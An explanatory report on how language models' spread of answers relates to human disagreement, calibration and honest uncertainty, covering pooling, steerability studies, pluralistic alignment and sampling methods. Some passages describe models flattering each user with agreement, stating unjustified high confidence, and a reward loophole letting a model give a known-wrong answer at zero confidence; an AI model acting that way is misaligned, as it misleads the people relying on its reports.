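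The large advantage of the fitted linear pool may come partly from its weights, which don't have to add up to one, rather than from averaging probabilities as such. Two weights of 0.4 would turn a pair of 50 percent forecasts into 40 percent, which helps if the models' probabilities for "yes" are usually too high. The fitted logarithmic pool can move forecasts towards or away from 50 percent, but it leaves a pair of 50 percent forecasts unchanged. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating the individual models can't generally explain why the pairs succeed, but the linear pool's ability to shift 50 percent forecasts could still explain part of the gap between the two formulas.

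Mixing models at random doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that the choice of models could matter more than their number, but that choosing the most dissimilar ones didn't consistently improve forecasts. A model can differ from the others simply because it forecasts poorly. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), letting models deliberate improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

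Human forecasts can supply information that models lack. On the 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106. It beat the market price alone because the system and the market made different mistakes.

On ForecastBench's public leaderboard of 20 April 2026, superforecasters led with 70.9 on an index where higher is better. An ensemble from Cassi AI was next with 67.9, and a single response from Gemini 3 Pro, without search, scored 67.8. The entries covered different sets of questions, so the 0.1 gap between the ensemble and the single response means very little. On market questions, the prompt for the single response also included the market's forecast, which already pools the views of many people.

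## What happens to disagreement between people?

Pooling people's probabilities can hide disagreement completely, because a group split into two confident camps can have the same pooled probability as a group in which everyone is unsure. In recent experiments, models trained hard towards one side of a values question almost stopped choosing the other side's answer, even when told to choose it. Models can often predict roughly how people will split on a question, but researchers disagree about what an assistant should do with those predictions.

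### Two groups with the same average

Suppose everybody in one group gives a claim a probability of 50 percent. In a second group, half the people say 95 percent and the other half say 5 percent. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, is 50 percent for both groups. The logarithmic pool, which averages the log-odds, is also 50 percent for both, because the second group's log-odds of 2.94 and −2.94 average to zero, which corresponds to 50 percent.

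Someone who sees only the 50 percent can't tell which group it came from, although the two groups call for different responses. If nobody in the group has much evidence, the next step is to look for some. If the group is split into two confident camps, it makes more sense to ask what each one knows or assumes that the other doesn't.

We can measure what the pooled number leaves out with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two outcomes has an entropy of 1. If *p* is the linear pool and *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s distribution, the pool's entropy has two parts:

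−Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*) = average of [−Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*) log₂ *p*ᵢ(*x*)] + average of [Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*) log₂ (*p*ᵢ(*x*) / *p*(*x*))]

We can derive this by replacing the first *p*(*x*) on the left with the average of the *p*ᵢ(*x*) and writing log *p* as log *p*ᵢ − log (*p*ᵢ / *p*). The first resulting term is people's average uncertainty. The second is the average KL divergence between each person's distribution and the pool, which is zero only if everybody agrees.

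| Group | Entropy of the pool | Average individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody says 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half say 95%, half say 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Rescaling hides the disagreement in the logarithmic pool too, as it did with the two temperature forecasts.

The 60/30/10 split in the running example has an entropy of 1.30 bits. Counting samples can't show how much of that comes from disagreement among the writers the base model learned from and how much from each writer's own uncertainty. We could separate the two by having the model answer as each side in turn, but this works only if it can still take either side when told to.

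### Training towards one side

That ability is called steerability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how it changes when training favors one side. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six dimensions of cultural values. One dimension runs from group goals to individual goals. Another concerns uncertainty, with questions such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open.

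For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made twelve copies. They did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4. They trained all three to imitate the favored answers, and also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama with RLHF. They then tested the models on questions left out of training, including every question about work or family.

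Under a neutral prompt, the models came to favor the trained side on almost every question, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. A model that favors one view can still be steerable, meaning that it adopts another view on request. To measure steerability, the researchers described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it, then did the same for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

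A model might fail this test because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but declines to give it. To distinguish these cases, a second test gave the model the same two answers and a description of one side, and the model had to pick the answer that matched. A model that passes the second test but fails the first is declining, while one that fails both apparently can't identify the view.

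The table shows the results for Llama after training by imitation. It includes a second experiment, on political survey questions, in which the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Each default figure starts at 50 percent because it averages over copies trained in opposite directions.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
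|---|---|---|---|
| *Cultural values* | | | |
| Gives the trained side's answer by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| *Politics* | | | |
| Gives the trained side's answer by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 13% | 33% | 64% |

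On the cultural questions, steerability almost disappeared. The model also failed the recognition test on most of the questions where it didn't follow the instruction, so refusal seemed to explain only a small share of the failures. The researchers then trained the collapsed models further on recognition questions alone. Steerability returned, and the default mostly stayed where the first training had put it. A developer could therefore keep a firm default without giving up the other views.

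It is less clear that the models had lost the ability to recognize the other side. One-sided training taught them to pick one side's answer whenever they were given such a pair, and that alone would make them fail the recognition test. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may directly improve performance on the other. In the political experiment, recognition improved during one-sided training while steerability fell, which doesn't fit the idea that recognition drives steerability.

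The models also did much better when they answered in their own words. A judge model rated their answers from 1 to 7, where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. When told to take the side that training opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before the training and 5.12 after it, so it still leaned towards the requested side, although it almost never chose that side's answer from a list. Recognition training raised the score to 6.63 among valid answers, but one of the twelve copies then gave valid answers only 21 percent of the time.

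RLHF also shifted the default and reduced steerability. With the weakest KL penalty, Llama gave the trained side's answer 92 percent of the time, and a 75 to 25 majority among simulated raters had about the same effect as a unanimous one, so training again exaggerated a majority. Steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty on the multiple-choice questions, but in free text it ended up lowest under some of the stronger penalties.

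Dierking and colleagues made the training one-sided to trace its effects. Deployed assistants are usually trained with a combination of many aims and values, so the results do not describe them. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so its results show the effect of adding one-sided training, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

There is also some evidence about ordinary assistants. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that released instruction-tuned models had trouble adapting to the perspective in a prompt. The tuned Gemma and Qwen models were also worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons. This suggests that ordinary post-training causes a real loss, but one far smaller than a fall from 88 percent to 0.9.

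### Can models predict how people disagree?

An assistant that always gives the same answer may still be able to describe how people's answers divide, as GPT-4o did with American survey questions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 45 models. It combined 20 datasets of human answers, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and had each model predict the share of people who chose each option. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

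Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 80 percent of the maximum entropy, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The base models did better on the most divided questions.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. They estimate that better instruction-following added 6.5 points and narrower predictions subtracted 1.7. But the base models' advantage on divided questions may not show much knowledge of people. None of them scored above 16 overall, so their predictions were not much better than giving every answer an equal share, which is nearly right when people are evenly split.

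Training a model to reason can make it worse at predicting disagreement between people. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of human raters would call a post hateful, see a certain emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. They compared RLHF assistants with reasoning models built from the same base models but trained with rewards for checkable answers, as in math and code.

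On items where at least a third of raters had disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the RLHF assistants in only 18 percent of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed, they came closer in 62 percent. Telling the RLHF assistants to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70 percent of comparisons on the divided items, so writing out the reasoning was not itself the problem. In 40 cases that Ni and colleagues read where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models usually focused on the labeling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way.

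Neither kind of model did well on the divided items. Their average errors ranged from 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and setup. Always predicting 50 percent would have been off by at most 17 points, although nobody could have known in advance which items were divided.

Predicting disagreement is also a different skill from being calibrated. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item that 60 percent of raters label one way and 40 percent the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100 percent confidence is right, so its calibration error is zero. But as a prediction of how people will divide, that 100 percent leaves out the 40 percent who chose the other label.

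This may explain why, on the divided items, asking for the percentage was more accurate than sampling ten answers in 98 percent of comparisons. But the researchers had asked the sampled models for the most likely label, so repeating the majority's label ten times was a good answer. Sampling was also better at identifying the majority.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) also found that asking a model for percentages usually worked better than sampling its answers. The researchers tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys about health, public opinion and values. For the strongest model in each of five families, the average match with human answers was 80 out of 100 when they asked for percentages and 64 when they sampled five answers. Telling the model to imagine a person of a certain age, sex or other background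 made little difference, with scores of 81 and 64 respectively.

Using some real data helped more. Kambhatla and colleagues compared predictions with human answers on some of the questions, fitted a correction and applied it to the others. This improved the match by an average of 16.3 percent, and as few as one to ten example distributions were enough to help, but the correction made predictions worse for some groups of people. It also brought models that had scored between 54 and 72 with sampling to within about 2.5 points of each other, so much of the gain may come from learning how people usually spread their answers rather than from the models' specific predictions.

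More recent models predict the answers of groups within a country well when they start from a real survey result. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 a country's overall answers and had them predict those of groups within it, such as an age band. On a set of recent surveys, between 3.7 and 3.9 percent of a group's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real result. Using the national figure for every group gave 5.1 percent, so the models added useful information, but most of the accuracy came from the national figure. Imam's company sells a rival model trained on published survey results, and the Claude models were more accurate than it on new questions.

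Even a perfect prediction of survey answers would not distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. A survey that allows only "yes" or "no" makes undecided people pick a side, so both groups in the opening example could produce 50 percent "yes". A model can also match the overall shares without representing individuals well. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated respondents can match human averages while varying too little, and that models understate the differences within identity groups.

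### Three aims for an assistant

Suppose someone asks how much an adult child owes an aging parent. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an assistant could respect the fact that people disagree. It could present all the reasonable views in one reply (Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable). It could adopt whichever view the user requests (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people in some population do (distributional pluralism).

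Presenting the range of views is the only one of the three that lets a single reader see the disagreement without asking for it. It may also require little change. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that longer assistant replies already tend to include a few perspectives. But covering the range differs from sounding neutral. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

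The main objection to including several views is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but said it was fine for others to go on questioning it. Journalists often create false balance because they want to be fair. Giving both sides equal weight works for opinions, but when one side is wrong about a fact, the truth need not lie in between. Repeating a false claim can persuade people to believe it, even in a report that corrects it.

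An assistant can't use the amount of disagreement to decide whether to present both sides. A group in which half the people are 95 percent sure and half are 5 percent sure has 0.71 bits of disagreement whether the subject is Obama's birthplace or duties to parents. Sorensen and colleagues leave this problem partly open. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive or if large parts of the population agree with it, so a popular falsehood could qualify, although they allow developers to add further restrictions. They also suggest stating how much support each answer has. For a factual question, that would have to mean support from evidence, since counting believers could make a falsehood look stronger.

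*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that an AI assistant present several views, or adopt a requested one, only when the dispute is a legitimate trade-off between values and no view falls below an objective minimum standard. This would rule out false balance about Obama's birthplace, but someone still has to decide what the standard is and which disputes are about values.

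Pressure from users doesn't always lead to false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would retreat from settled science when a user was skeptical, and none did. A measure of language asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled in a Llama model's replies, from 0.066 to 0.185, and barely changed in a Mistral model's. But the models were answering as they normally would, so the test doesn't show what would happen if developers trained them to present a range of views.

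An assistant that adopts a requested view doesn't have to fit every position into one reply. This is useful for writing a speech or preparing for a debate, and it lets one assistant serve people with different values. But developers still have to decide which views to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can lead to stereotypes. *SimBench* gives some reason for concern, since models' predictions got worse when they had to answer for a particular group instead of the general population, especially when the group was defined by how religious its members were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed a lot, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary questions.

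A steerable assistant can also tell people only what they already believe. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that an assistant can give many different views across its users while agreeing with each one. If the two camps in the example each get an assistant that argues for their own side, the answers are as varied as the opinions, but nobody hears an objection.

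Matching a population's proportions is the natural aim for simulating a survey, because the researcher wants to see the spread of answers. It has drawbacks for answering one person, who would get just one view, chosen at random. The assistant would also repeat harmful or false opinions as often as people hold them, unless developers first removed the unreasonable ones. And for many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how often people give each answer.

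Someone also has to choose the reference population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should always state whose judgments define success, whether everybody's, one country's or a smaller group's. An assistant used around the world has no obvious reference population, and a majority view in one population could be a minority view in another. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, a method for controlling how often each view appears, but the developer still has to choose the proportions.

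Dierking and colleagues also defend giving a plain default when the assistant knows nothing about the user. An assistant may suggest a recipe with meat or dairy to someone who just asks for dinner ideas, as long as it switches once it learns that the person is vegan. That default does little harm, because vegans know to mention what they don't eat. But someone who asks what they owe a parent may not realize that the answer depends on contested values, so they may never think to ask for another view.

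## Can one reply report the spread honestly?

A model can describe the spread of its answers well in one reply if it first reads several of them. Models that tried to describe their spread without doing this mostly did worse than if they had given a single answer. Training can teach a model to state a well-calibrated confidence, but that number may not match how its answers vary. Neither the stated confidence nor the variation in the model's answers shows how far people disagree.

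### Three things a reply can be right about

Suppose someone asks a model which of three explanations for a historical event, A, B or C, is correct. When sampled repeatedly, the model answers A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. On questions where its answers split this way, the most common answer is right 45 percent of the time. Historians are evenly divided between A and B, and none accepts C.

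| A report can be | Compared with | Correct report here |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model's own repeated answers | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% |
| Calibrated | How often such answers prove right | A 45% |
| Accurate about the dispute | What people believe | A 50%, B 50% |

All three reports are true, but swapping their numbers would make them false. "There is a 60 percent chance that A is right" treats the model's split as a probability and is 15 points too high. "Sixty percent of historians favor A" misstates how many historians favor A. A reply that gives only "60 percent" for A leaves the reader to guess what the number refers to.

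When a base model answers directly, one number can often be both faithful and calibrated, because the share of its replies that give an answer usually matches how often that answer is right. Narrowing makes the share and the accuracy differ. Suppose an assistant answers A all 100 times, but A has only a 45 percent chance of being right. "I am certain of A" is faithful to how the assistant answers but badly calibrated. "A, with a 45 percent chance" is calibrated but doesn't show that the assistant always answers A. A report can also be closer to what people think than to how the model answers, as GPT-4o's description of American survey answers was.

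### Testing a reply against 50 samples

In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) built a test of how faithfully a one-reply summary can stand in for 50 sampled answers to a question. They take a further sampled answer, hide one word and have another model, the judge, predict it twice, first given the 50 samples and then given only the summary. The score is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over all the words of 50 such test answers.

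In the 60/30/10 example, suppose the hidden word is the answer itself. A judge that has read the samples should give A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the summary is just "A", the judge will put nearly all the probability on A, about 40 percentage points too much. "Probably A, but possibly B or C" reduces the distance, and exact percentages can bring it to zero. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the distance is zero only if the summary gives the judge as much information about further answers as the samples do.

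In one small example, a model was asked seven times who received the first Nobel Prize in physics. Four answers named Wilhelm Röntgen, which is correct, two named Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one named Henri Becquerel. The summary "Röntgen" scored 102, where lower is better. A summary that called Röntgen most likely and mentioned the others scored 84. The score didn't reach zero because some of the answers also described the laureates' work. Adding the two wrong answers rightly improved the score, because the test measures how faithfully a summary reports what the model answered.

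The test picked the better of two summaries 93 percent of the time when the worse one was accurate but left out some possibilities or details. It was less sensitive to weights. It picked a summary that expressed the weights in words over a bare "A or B or C" 73 percent of the time, and it picked one with percentages over the bare list 80 percent of the time. Human raters also compared summaries of answers to 200 trivia questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the test's agreement with the raters' majority was 0.69, and individual raters' agreement with one another was 0.72.

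Kirchhof and colleagues point out that pasting all 50 samples into the reply would probably score very well on the test, though nobody would want to read it. They therefore report the length of each summary next to its score.

### What models report unaided

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 assistants and four models trained to reason on 3,000 factual questions. Each model gave its single most likely reply, then tried to list all the answers it considered possible. In another method, sample-and-summarize, it instead read 10 or 20 of its own answers and described them in one reply. The table shows scores for some of the larger models.

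| Model | Most likely reply | Reasons about the possibilities, then summarizes | Summarizes 10 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 97 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 91 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | 96 | 86 |

Listing possibilities unaided lowered the score for all five. A few small models improved, but by only 1 or 2 points. With 20 samples to read, 15 of the 16 assistants scored higher than their most likely reply, and the smallest tied with it. People who summarized samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions. So the model could write a good summary, but it apparently couldn't produce the right content for one without its own answers as input.

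The most likely reply can be hard to beat, because when all of a model's samples give the same answer, that answer is already the best summary. The samples from Qwen2.5 72B contained more than one answer on 46 percent of the questions, and on those a single reply left out real alternatives.

Reasoning about the alternatives created the opposite problem. On 36 percent of all questions, the model's summary offered several answers although its samples contained only one. The summary offered several answers on 85 percent of the questions where the samples disagreed and 67 percent of those where they agreed, or 75 percent overall. A reader who sees alternatives in such a summary therefore learns very little about whether the model would ever give them.

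Those additions did include some correct answers. On one set of questions taken from web searches, a judge model found the true answer in 71.3 percent of the most likely replies, 72.2 percent of the lists written without reasoning, 74.1 percent of the lists written with reasoning, and 76.0 percent of the sample-and-summarize replies. The sample-and-summarize replies were also shorter than the lists written with reasoning, so naming more candidates doesn't explain their higher score. About a quarter of them still didn't contain the true answer, and no summary of the samples could have supplied an answer the model never gave.

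Reading ten samples raised the average time per question from 1.6 to 3.7 seconds, and 20 samples raised it to 4.5. The samples don't depend on one another, so a computer can draw them at the same time, which probably explains why ten samples didn't take ten times as long. Each sample still adds computation. Replies also grew from about 105 characters to 175 with ten samples and 219 with 20. Reasoning models took 7.0 seconds with ten samples and 2.0 seconds for a direct answer.

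Kirchhof and colleagues also tried to train a Qwen model to write such summaries without drawing samples first, by giving it 10,000 good ones to imitate. Its summaries improved on the training questions but not on new ones, even from the same collection, so it had probably memorized the summaries instead of learning to report its own spread of answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better unaided.

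### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Models may learn to state a single confidence number more easily than to list every rival answer with its weight. Without special training, though, those numbers are unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models stated an average confidence of 94 percent however good or bad their explanations were. In another experiment, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user's words were anxious, which is when a reader may need them most. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes the general pattern.

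A reward for right answers alone gives a model no reason to admit doubt, since a guess can earn something and an admission earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a remedy that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model states an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward depends on both. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and training subtracts the Brier score of *q* in either case. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

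*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns it *p*² on average. That rises with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If the chances of A, B and C are 60, 30 and 10 percent, answering A and stating 60 percent confidence earns 0.36 on average, while doing the same with B or C earns 0.09 or 0.01. Without the reward for a right answer, leaving only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

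The ideal model under this reward replies "A, 60 percent" every time. Its answers no longer vary, but readers can still tell from the 60 percent that A may be wrong, as they could from the spread of answers. They can no longer tell that B and C were the alternatives, or which of the two was more likely.

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) use the spread of a model's answers to set the training target for its reported uncertainty. They draw several answers to each training question and measure how much their meanings vary. They convert that measure into a probability of error by Platt scaling on questions with known answers, and train the model to output the probability without drawing the samples. If the target is a 40 percent chance of error, an output of 10 percent earns a reward of 0.70, and anything from 35 to 45 percent earns the maximum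 of 0.95. The answers are already fixed when the model outputs the probability, so it can't raise its reward by answering badly.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on trivia and search questions, then tested it on new questions of the same kinds and on grade-school math. The table gives calibration error in percentage points. Separation measures how well the stated number distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

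| Training | Error, trivia and search | Separation, trivia and search | Error, math | Separation, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 52 | 32.2 | 54 |
| None, but reasons about its doubt | 34.2 | 66 | 22.3 | 62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7 | 83 | 33.3 | 67 |
| Target from the spread | 7.2 | 82 | 3.2 | 67 |

The Brier reward and the target from the spread separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, and differed mainly in the scale of the stated probabilities. On math, the Brier-trained model ranked which answers were more likely to be right about as well as the other model, but its stated probabilities were off by 33 points. One new subject and one small assistant aren't enough to show that the other model's better scale would hold elsewhere, and Jenane and colleagues call for tests on more models.

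The method needs some spread in the model it starts from. If an assistant gave the same answer every time it was asked a question, the measured scatter would be zero whether the answer was right or wrong, and training would teach it to state the same doubt about everything. Any narrowing of the model's answers before this training therefore limits what the training can recover.

Measuring the spread also requires deciding which answers count as different. Two numbers can have similar embeddings even when only one is correct. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) designed the target in *SAGE* to keep numbers, symbols and answer categories distinct. They train only the part of the reply that expresses uncertainty, and report lower calibration error and less overconfidence on factual, mathematical and multiple-choice questions.

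*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model to choose hedges that match how consistent its own samples are, without adjusting them for accuracy. A version that stated numbers did about as well as those that used words. The paper suggests that numbers could also make it possible to adapt the wording to each user, since people attach different probabilities to a word such as "probably".

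A reply can also give a probability to each of several answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) compared this with stating one confidence number, using a small Llama model trained with a reward for both correctness and calibration. On open questions, stating a distribution cut the calibration error from 0.299 to 0.094, while accuracy stayed at 28 to 29 percent. Having to leave some probability for other answers may have lowered the model's confidence in its top answer. But on questions from the closed set, the error fell only from 0.308 to 0.290, and the model was right just 37.5 percent of the time, so its probabilities there were still unreliable.

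This format comes closest to what a reader of the 60/30/10 example needs, because it lists the competing answers and gives a probability for each. But the experiment compared those probabilities with the right answers, not with the model's own samples. Its result doesn't contradict the failure Kirchhof and colleagues found, because a model can learn roughly how often it is right without learning which other answers it would have given.

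### How readers respond

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research finding that people like to express uncertainty in words but prefer to receive it in numbers. Words are easier to take in, while numbers are more precise and encourage people to reason about them. In either format, readers may act differently on the same information. Two people told that a treatment "will probably work" may make different decisions because one tolerates more risk, and both decisions can be sensible.

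*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies showing that confident wording tends to raise trust even when the answer is wrong, and that hedged wording tends to lower it. Its own experiment varied the tone of an AI's explanations by changing only a few words, such as "might", "likely" or "definitely", and assigned the tone at random, regardless of whether the explanation contained an error. That makes the effect of tone easy to isolate, but in ordinary use, trusting hedged answers less is sensible only if they are wrong more often. Otherwise, readers end up trusting an assistant that hides its doubts more than one that admits them.

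That could also affect training. If the raters who compare replies also favor confident ones, preference training will reward confidence whether or not it is justified. In line with this, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a finding that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and seldom hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the same danger for people reading in languages other than English.

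Showing people an AI's level of certainty does affect them, though perhaps not by much. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice. They rated their confidence in those decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference was small but statistically significant, and people remained fairly confident even when the AI's certainty was low. Adding an explanation, including one about the uncertainty, did not change their confidence.

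An AI's answer can also replace a reader's own doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer a question or withhold judgment. Making AI advice available sharply reduced how often they withheld, and the advice nearly doubled their confidence. Offering some participants money for accuracy didn't restore their caution. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding, so answering paid on average only if they were more than 50 percent likely to be right.

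That result means an assistant does more harm when it doesn't state its uncertainty, because readers may stop being cautious on their own. It doesn't show that hedged replies would restore their caution, since the comparison was between having AI advice and not having it.

A reply with several answers is harder to judge just by how much people trust it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses better measures. In its experiment, people gave an answer and then saw advice from one AI or from several that could disagree. The paper counts how often people switched to an AI's right answer and, separately, how often they kept their own right answer when an AI was wrong. A reply could raise one rate and lower the other. If A is right and the assistant says "A, but possibly B", someone who had chosen C may switch to A, while someone who had chosen A may switch to B.

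The experiment studied several advisers, not one reply that lists weighted alternatives, and people may respond differently to disagreement between sources than to one source's doubts. In a long reply, one percentage at the end also can't show which of twenty sentences is doubtful. *U-Lens* (2026) therefore studies how to help readers find the uncertain parts and decide what to do about them.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

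Developers can also make honest uncertainty an explicit aim. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, as the company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear directly on the spread of answers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "honesty and transparency" includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

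OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update had already added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification matters when a question assumes something untrue. If someone asks why A caused an event that A didn't cause, even a careful report of three possible reasons would mislead, because it would express doubt about the reasons and leave the premise unquestioned.

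Asking an assistant to be truthful about its own uncertainty is most naturally read as asking for faithfulness, meaning that the doubt it reports should match how much its answers vary. An assistant that would answer A every time could faithfully report no doubt, even if it was often wrong. Faithfulness is also hard to achieve, because the models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested could not reliably describe their own alternative answers without reading samples of them. An instruction to be open about uncertainty may therefore produce plausible hedges that don't match how the model answers.

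Valuing human agency is a reason to show more than one view on contested questions. OpenAI made a similar demand in an earlier version of the Spec, writing in *sharing the latest model spec* that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. It also explained there that users and developers could override most of the guidelines, so a company might have been able to ask for short answers without alternatives.

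The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example for uncertainty would be a question that the model answers with A in all 100 samples, even though it is often wrong about that kind of question. Reporting full confidence would accurately reflect the samples, while reporting doubt would be calibrated, and the example would show which of the two an honest model should do.

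## Can the spread be kept or restored?

Developers and users can restore much of the lost spread, usually with some loss of quality. Asking an assistant for several answers at once reduces quality the least and works best on capable models. Changing the training objective can prevent the narrowing, but it may make the text longer or less readable. Each method also targets a particular split of answers, which may differ between the base model, the raters and the public.

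### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of the next token, which can restore some of the spread. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested this on two assistants with extra training on survey answers. Going from a temperature of 0 to 1 changed 3.7 percent of one model's answers and 7.1 percent of the other's, and the overall spread hardly changed. The test stopped at 1, though, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures restored much of the spread lost on survey questions but also produced more invalid answers.

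High temperatures produce invalid text because there are so many unsuitable tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one token has a 99 percent chance of coming next, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1 percent evenly. Their combined chance rises to 21 percent at a temperature of 1.4 and to 76 percent at 2. When Slocum and colleagues asked a preference-trained model for two-sentence stories at a temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into misspelled words and scraps of computer code.

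A model's text can also have the right amount of randomness but in the wrong places. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 gave an Olmo model's text the same entropy as its training data, but less of that text resembled real continuations.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the request instead. The prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. A narrowed model still gives its most typical reply, but the typical reply to this request is a varied list. In the running example, the assistant could write "A 60%, B 30%, C 10%" every time, and a program could use those weights to draw one answer.

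Verbalized sampling recovered much of the lost variety in poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. On a scale where 100 percent is maximum diversity, the base model scored 45 percent. After preference training, the model scored 11 percent when asked for one poem at a time and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling.

Some of the benefit comes just from asking for a list. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

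| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list of answers, without probabilities, produces nearly all of the gain on jokes but almost none of it on stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When models could give up to 100 answers, adding probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92 to 94 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 93 to 87 percent.

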